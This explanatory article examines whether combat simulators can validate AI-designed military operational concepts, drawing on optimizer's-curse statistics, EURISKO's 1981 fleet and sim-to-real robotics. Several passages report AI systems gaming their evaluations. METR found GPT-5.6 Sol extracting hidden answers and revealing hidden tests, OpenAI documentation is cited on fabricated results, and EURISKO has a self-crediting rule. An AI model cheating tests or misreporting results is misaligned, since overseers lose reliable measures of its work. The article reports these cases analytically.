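# Simulated combat and real war: how far simulation can validate AI-designed operational concepts

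## How AI systems design operational concepts in simulation

Armed forces test war plans in advance on maps, in field exercises and, since the second half of the twentieth century, on computers. A combat simulator is a computer model that takes both sides' actions and returns an outcome, such as ground held, ships sunk or soldiers lost. For most of the time that computers have been used this way, people wrote the plans and the simulator calculated the results. AI systems now write plans too. Because a simulated battle can run in seconds, they can try thousands of ways of fighting and return the one with the best score.

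It is still unclear how well that score predicts results in a real war. The simulator is an approximation, the enemy in it is usually software too, and nobody can rerun a war to check the prediction. But robots trained in imperfect simulators often work in the real world, so a simulator's imperfection alone doesn't make the score uninformative.

### What an operational concept is

An operational concept is a general plan for how forces will fight together to reach a military aim. For example, an island state expecting an invasion by sea might plan to hide missile launchers and drones inland, let the first wave land rather than fight the fleet offshore, spend two weeks sinking the supply ships that follow, and attack the landed troops once they run short of fuel. This plan is an operational concept because it assigns tasks to several kinds of force, puts those tasks in order, and depends on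 an assumption about what will defeat the enemy.

A tactic is narrower than an operational concept. A launcher crew that fires, drives two kilometres and hides before return fire arrives is using a tactic, and it could do the same under a quite different concept. The missile it fires is a weapon and contains no plan.

Evidence from one of these levels is not enough to validate the level above it. A test range can show that the missile hits, and drills can show that the crew gets away in time, but neither shows that the invader will run out of fuel in two weeks. By this measure, much of what researchers in 2026 call AI-generated operational planning is work on tactics.

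### Kinds of simulation, and what validation means

The US defence community classifies simulations by how much in them is real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment but only simulate killing each other, as when soldiers fight a mock battle wearing vests with laser sensors. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, the people and the equipment are both simulated, and a human only sets up the scenario and starts it.

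AI search depends on constructive simulation because it can run without people and faster than real time. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *IFPV*, a paper on a system that writes and tests battle plans, that constructive systems usually calculate outcomes from preset physical models, engagement rules and behaviour scripts. An opponent on a fixed script cannot respond to a new plan, and they warn that the test can then become target practice.

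Verifying a simulator means checking that the program does what its designers specified. Validating it means showing that it matches the real world well enough for a stated use. A simulator that moves a tank along a road at exactly the specified 40 kilometres an hour passes verification, but it can still fail validation if the real road is muddy and slows the tank down. Accreditation is the official decision to accept a model for a given use. The decision is specific to that use because a model good enough to estimate fuel consumption may be worthless for predicting whether a brigade will surrender.

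Huang and colleagues use "verification" differently, to mean running a plan in a simulator against an active opponent. This checks the plan but not the simulator.

### The design loop

The loop starts with an aim and a starting situation, including where the units are, what they carry and what the enemy has. The system then generates candidates. IFPV, built by a group at Zhengzhou University, divides this work among several language-model agents. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's success, losses and time, and a third writes a timed list of actions for every aircraft. A rule-based checker looks for impossible orders, such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries, and sends any errors back to be fixed.

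Next the system simulates each candidate. Huang and colleagues write one step of the simulation as

S_{t+1} = T_sim(S_t, a_blue, a_red, ξ)

S_t is the state of the battlefield at time step t (positions, health, ammunition, recent events). The two a terms are the actions of the planning side and its opponent, ξ is chance, and T_sim is the simulator's rule for computing the next state from all of these. Because chance affects the outcome, the system runs the same plan many times with different random numbers and averages the results.

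Scoring turns those runs into one number. The IFPV score is

PQS = λ₁·MSR − λ₂·CLA − λ₃·Φ(ADE)

MSR is the share of runs in which the plan destroys its target. CLA measures average aircraft losses and ammunition use. ADE measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned paths, and Φ rescales that distance to make it comparable with the other terms. A person chooses the three λ weights, and raising λ₂ moves cautious plans up the ranking even when the battle itself is unchanged.

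The system then selects the highest-scoring concepts, which already introduces some selection bias because the top score among many is likely to be partly luck. Finally, it varies the selected concepts and repeats the process. In the island example, a variation might be to hold back more launchers or to attack on day ten instead of day fourteen. IFPV follows this last step only loosely. It gives the ranking to a commander, and Huang and colleagues add that the ranking can also serve as feedback to the plan generator.

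Reinforcement learning combines most of these steps. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next given what it knows. It begins with nearly random actions, receives rewards from the simulator and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The current policy is the candidate, and each learning update is a variation. Huang and colleagues point to two drawbacks. Training takes a very large number of simulated battles, and the learned policy often fits its training environment so closely that a new weapon or a different deployment can make it perform worse.

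Language models need fewer tries because they were trained on a good deal of writing about war and can propose a plausible plan at once. But their plans may contain conflicting orders or manoeuvres that no aircraft can fly. Language models also play the enemy or help with adjudication, the decision about what happened in a game. Adjudication is what made the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 notorious. A model that writes a plan and also plays against it may miss the same weaknesses in both roles, and Huang and colleagues left that pairing out of one comparison for a similar reason.

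### The reality gap and the performance gap

Robotics researchers have the clearest vocabulary for what can go wrong between a simulator and the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates two quantities that people often confuse.

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. For the way things move and change, they write it as

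G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ]

Here s is a state and a is an action. T_sim(·|s,a) gives the probabilities of the possible next states in the simulator, and T_real(·|s,a) gives the same for reality. D measures how much the two differ, and E averages this difference over states and actions that occur in the real world. A second formula of the same form compares simulated and real sensor readings.

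The performance gap concerns one fixed policy:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

π is the policy, or in this setting the operational concept. J_sim(π) is the score it earns on average in the simulator, J_real(π) is the score it earns on average in reality, and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Each J is an expected sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, π(b_t)) ]

The sum runs over time steps t from 0 to the end of the run. The true state at step t is s_t, and b_t is the decision-maker's belief about that state, based on past observations. The policy π uses that belief to pick the action π(b_t), and R is the reward for that action. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it is raised to the power t so that later rewards count for less. E is the average over all possible runs. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat, with no discounting, a concept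 that wins 80% of simulated wars and would win 55% of real ones has a performance gap of 0.25.

Aljalbout and colleagues stress that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. A policy can transfer from a flawed simulator to the real world if it is robust to the differences between them. Suppose the simulator has the island's missiles flying 10% too fast. A concept that hides launchers for days and attacks slow supply ships hardly depends on missile speed, so the error barely affects the result. A concept that needs every missile to arrive within the same ten seconds could fail because of it. Since the same simulator may be good enough for one concept and useless for another, describing it as "high-fidelity" in general is not very informative.

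The formula has limits when applied to war. A concept that loses every battle both in the simulator and in reality has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not show that a plan is good. Because G is an absolute value, it is the same whether the simulator is too pessimistic or too optimistic by a given amount, although optimistic errors are far more dangerous to a commander. A staff choosing between concepts also mostly needs the simulator to rank them correctly, which it can do even when the gap is large. If it adds 20 points to every candidate's score, for example, the ranking does not change.

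J_real is harder to measure. A robotics laboratory can estimate it by running a policy a hundred times on the real machine and averaging the results. A campaign happens once, if at all, against one enemy and under one set of chance events, so J_real for a campaign-level concept is clearly defined but can't be measured directly.

### What exists in 2026

The two research systems are described in the most detail. For one of them, IFPV, Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments in ACTS, a simulator whose battles are much simpler and shorter than a real campaign. Bombers and fighters attack a command centre behind air defences on a flat two-dimensional map, and a run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. A weapon's chance of hitting falls linearly with distance and is zero beyond its maximum range.

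The main result is that IFPV raised the mission success rate by 19.4%, from 0.72 to 0.86, over a single language model writing the plan in one go. This was against a simpler opponent called No_Brain. The harder opponent was a language model fine-tuned on flight paths from the same simulator, which predicted where the attackers would go and placed its fire accordingly. IFPV's plans succeeded in 61% of runs against this opponent, averaged over an easy and a difficult setting, compared with 49.33% for the best competing planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

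Their tables also show how much a score depends on the simulated enemy. Plans that Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote for the easy setting succeeded 4% of the time against the fine-tuned opponent and 66.67% of the time against another language model, GLM-5. In a separate test of seven plans against three opponents, a different plan came first against each opponent. Some of that variation may be noise, because the number of runs is unclear. The appendix specifies 100, but 100 runs cannot produce the 53.3% success rate that appears in those results.

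Huang and colleagues also had human experts rank seven plans. The experts ranked Plan 1 first, and Plan 6 came first in the simulation. The paper presents this as evidence that expert ranking cannot replace simulation, but it could equally be evidence against the simulator, since there is no real outcome to compare either ranking with.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that works at a still lower level, with one squad of about ten soldiers attacking another in a digital copy of a training village in California. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator called RIDE, which ran at 50 times normal speed. Its only inputs were its own position and the expected position of its objective. The simulation had no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and soldiers could not take cover in buildings. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the time a small unit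 has to plan.

Training finished in time, but none of the five variants reached the ratio of enemy losses to own survival that would count as success. Three of them earned average rewards between 7.75 and 8.66 without killing or losing anyone, so even inside the simulator a high reward did not mean the mission had succeeded. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a locally good path. His table of rewards suggests a more specific reason. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, which adds up to as much as 10 points over the 5,000 steps of an episode, if every step is a decision. Destroying a squad of ten earned about 9.5, so walking towards the enemy may have earned as much as beating it. Corbett now proposes to start the learning from the human leader's plan, but he has not yet tested this.

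The US Air Force works on a larger scale with WarMatrix, a system that connects existing combat models, data and AI tools for use in wargames. It first used the system in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 participants played more than six moves of 24 hours each, and physics-based models helped to decide the outcomes. Human judgment stayed central to planning and adjudication. GE 26 tested the tool, along with concepts and force designs under discussion, against a simulated conflict, but the Air Force does not mention any AI-designed concept.

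The U.S. Air Force claims in its briefing *WarMatrix* that users cut the time for preparing wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80%. This figure does not measure accuracy. The briefing describes one module that uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action, and another that uses language models for research, planning and analysis. AI generation of courses of action is on the development roadmap but is not among the features of the first working version. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulation technology that runs 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes, and one machine could simulate more than 300 of them in a day.

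Those campaigns would leave out the fog of war. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that this fog, even on the US side, is "not something we really know how to incorporate". Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, quotes him suggesting that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. Niewood also plans to use the same tools to explore courses of action for both sides, which would at least set a candidate concept against an enemy looking for its own best move.

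The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a wargame that the centre held in Norway on 28 November 2025 to test language models as umpires, player assistants, scenario writers and commanders of a faction. When the models played a whole game alone, they told a coherent story but made critical errors of procedure. With human players, they explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. They improved markedly once the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format. The centre measured the models' performance throughout against the game's own rulebook. A model that tells a convincing story while breaking the rules is poorly suited to judging new concepts, because people will remember the story.

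The US Marine Corps scheduled its Mindgame tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, with service members playing a commercial simulation against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes the Marine Corps as saying that the AI generates and adapts courses of action during play. Human opponents are a harder test than scripted ones, but both sides still fight under the simulator's physics.

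A memo of 9 January 2026 underlies much of the US work. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called for reinventing operational concepts as if current AI had existed when people first wrote them. Ender's Foundry, one of seven lead projects, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation, development and operations. Swarm Forge is to pair combat units with technology firms to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI. The memo could both strengthen and weaken validation. Hegseth demanded constant field experiments with feedback within days, but he also listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

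Swarm Forge is the part that uses real hardware. In January DefenseScoop (2026) reported a demonstration at Camp Blanding in which one operator sent three types of armed drone against targets at almost the same time. The official who described it cited the targets struck, which is evidence of control and timing but little evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy who jams, moves or shoots back. According to MeriTalk, the project later sought proposals for "validated swarm packages", including tactics, that could be passed to units within 90 days. Lockheed Martin says it demonstrated offensive and defensive swarm behaviour at the Crucible, a trial event held in June. Even a fully successful trial of this kind would validate only a tactic and its equipment, not an operational concept.

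### Use in war

No published account of these programmes reports that a force has used an AI-designed operational concept in war. The closest claim is vague and comes from a panel reported by AFCEA (2026), a defence electronics association, where an official from the Pentagon's AI office credited a mission's success to a new approach built on digital tools rather than to doctrine. That sounds more like people improvising with software than a concept found by a search in a simulator. Corbett mentions AI projects linked to targeting and battlespace management, but helping to choose targets also falls short of designing a way to fight.

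Nobody has publicly compared an AI-designed concept's score in simulation with its result in combat. Such a case could be secret, since a force that had won with such a concept would have good reason not to disclose it. The evidence on whether simulated scores carry over to combat is therefore indirect. It comes from machines that learned in simulation and then flew or walked in the real world, from exercises whose lessons were later tested in combat, and from the war in Ukraine.

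## Why a search finds the errors in its simulator

Every simulator, whether of war or anything else, overrates some concepts and underrates others. A search that keeps the highest-scoring concepts will tend to keep overrated ones, so their scores can mislead. The more concepts the search tries, the more extreme the errors it can find.

### The optimizer's curse

The score of any candidate can be written as

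simulated score = true value + error

The true value is what the concept would earn on average in a real war (J_real in the performance gap). The error is positive when the simulator overrates the concept. Even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, the winner's error will be positive on average, because when two concepts are equally good, the one with the larger error gets the higher score.

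*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. In its simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often has the highest estimate even without a favorable error. The *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in its simulation.

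An AI search has far more than three candidates. Suppose one scores 1,000 operational concepts by their percentage chance of winning, and that the true values and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring concept scores about 23 points above the average candidate.

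How much of that is real depends on how widely the true values vary compared with the errors:

expected true advantage = [σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)] × advantage in score

σ_T is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_E that of the errors. Here both are 5, so the fraction is one half and the winner is really about 11 points better than average. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

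| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true advantage | Best true advantage on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 24.3 |

Selection has produced a large real gain of 11 points, whereas a staff that drew one of the 1,000 concepts at random would gain nothing on average. But the gain in score is twice the real gain, and the search has probably missed the best concept on the list.

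A less accurate simulator makes the winner look better. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, the winner scores about 36 points above average but is really only 7 points better than average. A staff that compared two simulators by their top scores would choose the less accurate one.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Part of the error comes from chance in the simulated battles. After 100 runs, chance typically shifts a success rate near 50% by about five points. With 10,000 runs per concept, that falls to half a point. If chance were the only error, the winner would then score about 16 points above average, and nearly all of that lead would be deserved. Testing 1,000 concepts this way would take 10 million runs. Even at 10,000 times real time, the speed the US Air Force was looking for, one machine would need about 82 years to simulate that many 30-day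 campaigns, but a large enough computing budget would solve this problem.

More runs don't help with errors built into the model. If a simulator lets trucks cross a swamp at road speed, it does so in every run, and 10,000 runs only measure the wrong result more precisely. If all five points of error in the example are of this kind, the winner still scores 23 and is worth 11 after any number of runs.

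Some built-in errors come from numbers that the designers do not know, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a robot learns on a sample of n simulators that differ in such numbers. They define the simulation optimization bias as

b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

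θ stands for the settings of the policy and ξ for one set of physical numbers. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score under those numbers, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over the n sampled simulators. The first term is the top score that the search can expect to see. The second is the best that any single policy can really achieve, averaged over all possible values of ξ. The first term can't be smaller, because the search picks its policy after the sample is fixed and can fit whatever that sample happens to contain.

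Muratore and his colleagues also show that the expected top score never rises as n grows, so extra simulators either shrink the bias or leave it unchanged. The result holds only if the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulators. In their example, someone has to set a catapult's spring without knowing whether it will stand on Mars or Venus. Many trials on both planets lead to a good compromise, but that setting may be useless on Jupiter. A set of combat models has the same weakness if they all let trucks cross the swamp.

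The normal distribution in the worked example also understates the harm from simulator errors, because it makes very large errors very rare. A bug can add many points to the scores of the few concepts that happen to use it. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 concepts gain 40 extra points from a bug and are otherwise typical. One of them will almost certainly win, with a score about 51 points above average and a true advantage of about 5. The top score is then more than double what it was without the bug, and most of the benefit of searching is lost. If only one concept gains from the bug, it wins about 99% of the time and is hardly better on average than a concept drawn at random.

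In 2010, Koos and colleagues proposed that the solutions with the best simulated scores often depend on phenomena that the simulator models badly, according to the robotics review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). Aljalbout and colleagues include human behaviour among these phenomena, because simulators usually reduce people to simple agents with preset movements, and a policy can exploit wrong assumptions about them. Combat models contain many such assumptions, for example about when a unit breaks or surrenders.

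### EURISKO's fleets

The best-known case of a program that found a way of fighting by searching a rulebook comes from a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, held in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. Players designed space fleets and fought with them, each with an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that a single ship involved about fifty design choices, including armour, fuel, engines and weapons, and that a fleet might have as many as 100 ships. According to a forum thread by collins355, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, the rules also capped the technology level at 12 and the number of pilots at 200, and required the fleet to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length and to refuel from gas giants.

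Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford, won without having played before. He had given his program EURISKO descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, each with a rating of its worth up to 1,000. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and changed the designs. For example, armour against energy guns turned out to be cheap, so the energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100. Lenat left the program running at night, and in the morning he read the results, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. The process took weeks and some 10,000 battles.

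Most of Lenat's opponents brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle, Lenat lost 50 ships in four rounds and had 46 left, while his opponent lost 19 of 20. Most opponents surrendered within minutes.

The fleet also included a ship that Lenat called a lifeboat. In one simulated battle, a small, agile craft survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so EURISKO designed a ship on that principle, and then a ship with a giant accelerator weapon to kill enemy lifeboats. Players who later studied the design think the lifeboat served as a screen while damaged ships withdrew for repairs before returning. These special ships had some use in the final. *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post on the tournament, says that the runner-up brought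 a similar armoured fleet without them. A human designer had therefore reached much the same main idea, which suggests that the rules strongly favoured it.

For 1982 the organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat said such short notice would have left too little time to find a winning fleet in the first year. But by 1982 EURISKO had collected rules of thumb general enough to apply to the new version, and it won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

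Lenat reviewed EURISKO's work from the start of the search. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

Accounts of the ships contradict one another. The 1981 list has 75 armoured ships of one class, at 11,100 tons each, and 21 others, but *How David Beats Goliath*, an article on game design, quotes a retelling in which a thousand defenceless and immobile ships go into battle. Johnson calls the lifeboat unarmed, but players read its entry in the list as including a missile bay. Some accounts may have mixed up the 1981 and 1982 fleets. *Note to Self*, written without finding the 1982 list, describes that year's fleet as fast, numerous and unarmoured. The same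 writer guesses, in Pete's thread *Eurisko and TCS*, that the 1982 fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The title "national champion" is also doubtful, since *Note to Self* counts three separate tournaments in 1981 and no play-off between their winners.

The game's omissions matter more for a comparison with war than the exact ships do. In *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 discussion among players, Munn, Clark and colleagues noticed that no ship in the fleet could make an interstellar jump without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat, and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. The tournament did not simulate those 30 days, so the weakness did not matter there. One player also suspected that the fleet's many weak guns served as armour, because the rules let the defender choose which weapon of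 a given type a hit destroyed. The game also gave ships unlimited missiles and left commanders little room to manoeuvre.

The rules did not count crew losses either. The fleet won its first battle easily but lost 50 ships. A ship of the main class carried 131 people, so about 6,500 people would have been aboard. A real navy would need crews willing to serve on such ships, fuel to get home, somewhere to repair the surviving ships, and enough ships for the next battle. Lenat said that any finite set of rules was "a very incomplete approximation of reality", and that his human opponents had filled the gaps with realistic assumptions that EURISKO lacked.

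However, EURISKO practised under the rules that decided the tournament, so its performance gap was small and this was not a failure of transfer. Some of what it found may also be sound outside the game. Pete argues that the main battle line applied Lanchester's law, a classic model of combat in which a force's strength under aimed fire grows with the square of its numbers, but he regards the lifeboat as a loophole. The score rewarded both in the same way, so a staff that received this fleet as a recommendation would have to examine each part of the design to tell the sound tactic from the loophole.

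### Robots that slid along walls

A tournament's rules can't be compared with reality, but a robot simulator can. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether a simulator called Habitat could predict how well different navigation programs would steer a real robot to a given point without a map. They set up a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned it in 3D, and ran nine trained programs in both the room and the digital copy. The 405 runs in the real room took 40.5 hours.

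Under settings close to those of a 2019 competition, eight of the nine programs succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the simulator predicted the differences perfectly and 0 would mean it had no predictive value.

Much of the trouble came from collisions with walls. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many game engines do to make control smoother for human players. Programs trained by reinforcement learning had learned to use this by driving into walls and sliding round corners. Because Habitat measured each move as a straight line, some of their recorded paths ran through walls. The real robot can't slide this way because its bumper sensors stop it on contact.

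Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings and found that disabling sliding and adding no noise to the robot's movements gave the best match. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a second measure that also rewards short paths. The simulator ranked five of 36 pairs in the wrong order, down from nine. Later work with the same task, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), left sliding disabled.

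The size of the improvement is uncertain. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings and measured its correlation on the same nine programs they had used to choose it, so the figure of 0.844 itself has some selection bias. With only nine programs, a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The correlation of 0.18 also understates how useful the old settings were. On the measure that includes path length, the program that ranked first in simulation under those settings also did best in the room, although its simulated score was only 0.01 above those of two others.

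Real robots never move exactly as commanded, so adding movement noise should have made the simulator more realistic, but it predicted real performance best without any. The authors think their noise model may have been wrong. They discovered the problem only because they had real runs to compare with the simulated ones. No one has anything like 405 real runs of competing operational concepts, so an error like sliding in a campaign model could go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.

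### Exploits of the scoring itself

A search can also exploit the way its results are scored, even if the simulated physics is perfect. EURISKO once produced a rule of thumb whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked up the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator, so it was credited for them. In the US Army prototype AGAMOTTO, the reward for walking towards the objective may have been as large as the reward for defeating the enemy squad.

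Far more capable systems still exploit errors in their test environments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 June 2026 that it could not reliably measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

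The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, its normal practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but it has little reason to dispute the main point. R&D World reports that OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges cheating on tasks and fabricated research results.

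METR tested models on software tasks, not combat simulations, and notes that the wording of instructions may affect how often a model cheats. But planners such as IFPV are built on general-purpose language models too. METR also had advantages that a military staff would lack. It could read the model's unedited reasoning, and each task had an intended solution, so it could recognise a stolen answer. A new operational concept has no intended solution to compare it with, so a concept that wins because of a bug may look just like an original one.

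### Remedies and where they stop working

One remedy is to keep a second simulator out of the search and use it only to rescore the winner. In the worked example, if the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the winner's new score will average about 11 points, its true advantage, instead of 23. But two combat models may use the same weapon data and the same assumptions about morale. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the winner will still score about 21, and the staff will mistake this for confirmation. The test also becomes less independent each time a team rejects a winner and searches again until one passes, because the second simulator's scores are then helping to select the winner.

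A search can also use several simulators at once and rank concepts by their average score. If four simulators had independent errors of 5 points each, the error in their average score would be 2.5 points. The winning concept would then score about 18 points above the average concept, and its real value would be about 14.5 points above. Averaging therefore improves the choice of concept as well as the estimate of its value. Domain randomization, in which a program trains across many randomly varied versions of one simulator, uses the same idea. Neither method corrects an error that all the versions share. If every simulator leaves out fuel, a fleet like EURISKO's would win in all of them.

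Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the scores with Bayesian statistics, by pulling each score towards the average in proportion to its uncertainty. In the example, this halves the winner's 23-point advantage. The correction can change which concept wins only if some scores are less reliable than others. It would make sense to discount a concept more heavily when it is unlike anything tried in a real war, but nobody has measured how large a campaign model's errors are, so the size of the discount would be a matter of judgment.

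Human experts can examine the winning concepts and ask why each one wins. This works best on exploits that look absurd, such as a path through a wall. It works less well on a supply rate that is 20% too high, because the resulting plan looks ordinary. Experts may also reject good ideas because they are strange. By some accounts, the other players laughed at EURISKO's fleet before losing to it. A more useful check is to change a suspected rule and run the concept again, although someone has to suspect the rule first. If a fleet stops winning once its missiles can run out, its earlier wins depended on unlimited missiles.

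The transferability approach, which Koos and colleagues developed for robots, estimates where a simulator can be trusted. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes reality as a slow but accurate test and the simulator as a fast but partly accurate one. The program tests a few candidates on the real robot and uses the results to learn which kinds of behaviour the simulator predicts well. It then looks for candidates that score well and behave in those ways. This can steer a search away from errors nobody has thought of, which none of the other remedies does reliably, but it needs real trials of at least some candidates.

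## Transfer from simulation to real aircraft and robots

Engineers have trained machines in simulation and then used them in the real world despite simulator errors. Racing drones trained this way have beaten champion pilots, and AI software has flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot. These cases are the best evidence that engineers can make the gap between simulated and real performance small. But the engineers had a real machine to measure, and they corrected their simulators or their software after seeing how it behaved.

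### Where the physical errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the errors by the part of the system where they arise. Errors in dynamics concern how things move. When a robot's motors draw a lot of current, for example, the battery voltage drops and the motors deliver less torque than the policy was trained with. Few simulators include this effect, because the voltage also depends on the battery's temperature and age.

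Simulations can misrepresent what a machine senses. A simulated depth camera often has random noise of a fixed size, whereas a real one's measurements become less precise with distance and lose data at the edges of objects.

Actuation errors arise between the command and the movement. In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded torque instantly, but a real motor lags, and the manufacturer's firmware may alter the command before the motor receives it. Messages between a robot's computers can also arrive late or not at all. A robot that loses contact for too long may bring itself to a safe stop, which simulators almost never include.

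### Four remedies

System identification means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator's numbers to match. The engineers send known commands to the machine and record what it does. They then give the same commands to the simulator and adjust its masses, drag coefficients and delays until the two records agree. One measure of the remaining disagreement is the offline replay error:

E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²

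T is the number of time steps in the recording, and s_sim,t and s_real,t are the simulated and real states at step t. The error is zero if the simulator reproduces the recording exactly. But a car simulator tuned on gentle driving could reproduce that driving exactly and still simulate a skid incorrectly. System identification also can't correct a model whose basic assumptions are wrong. For example, if a simulator treats a rubber gripper as rigid, adjusting the mass or friction won't make it bend.

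Domain randomization trains a policy to work despite uncertainty about some of the simulator's numbers. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain number, such as 60% to 140% of the measured motor strength. The program draws new values from these ranges at the start of each training run, and the policy usually has to act without access to them. Over many runs, it learns behaviour that works acceptably across the whole range. This reduces performance, because a policy that must also work with weak motors cannot take full advantage of strong ones. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves, and others that estimate them from real recordings.

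A learned correction, or residual model, keeps the imperfect simulator and adds a term for its mistakes:

s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)

Here f_sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state and r is the correction. The engineers run a policy on the real machine, subtract the simulator's prediction from what happened at each step, and fit r to the differences. They then continue training in the corrected simulator. The correction can capture effects that nobody knows how to express as physical equations, but it is reliable only in situations similar to those recorded on the real machine.

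The remaining remedy, co-training, mixes real and simulated data in the training itself. The engineers record runs on the real machine and include some of them in each update of the policy. In its simplest form, the quantity that the training minimises is

L = α·L_real + (1 − α)·L_sim

L_real and L_sim are the policy's errors on real and simulated examples, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the real ones count. Without this weight, a few hundred real examples would have almost no influence among millions of simulated ones. The real examples steer the policy away from behaviour that works only in simulation, but they don't make the simulator more accurate. Niu and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, also penalise learning from simulated steps that differ greatly from the real dynamics.

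Only domain randomization can begin without data from the real machine. Even then, the survey's general procedure for transfer ends with a test in the real environment, after which engineers adjust the simulator and train again.

### Swift, 2023

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates.

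The simulator was close to the real drone before any learning began. It calculated each propeller's lift from the square of its speed and modelled the fall in battery voltage. The formula for drag and other aerodynamic forces came from real flights on the same track. The team also copied the firmware that turns commands into motor signals, including its quirks, and could predict those signals with an error below 1%.

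Swift's reward at each step was

r_t = r_prog + r_perc + r_cmd − r_crash

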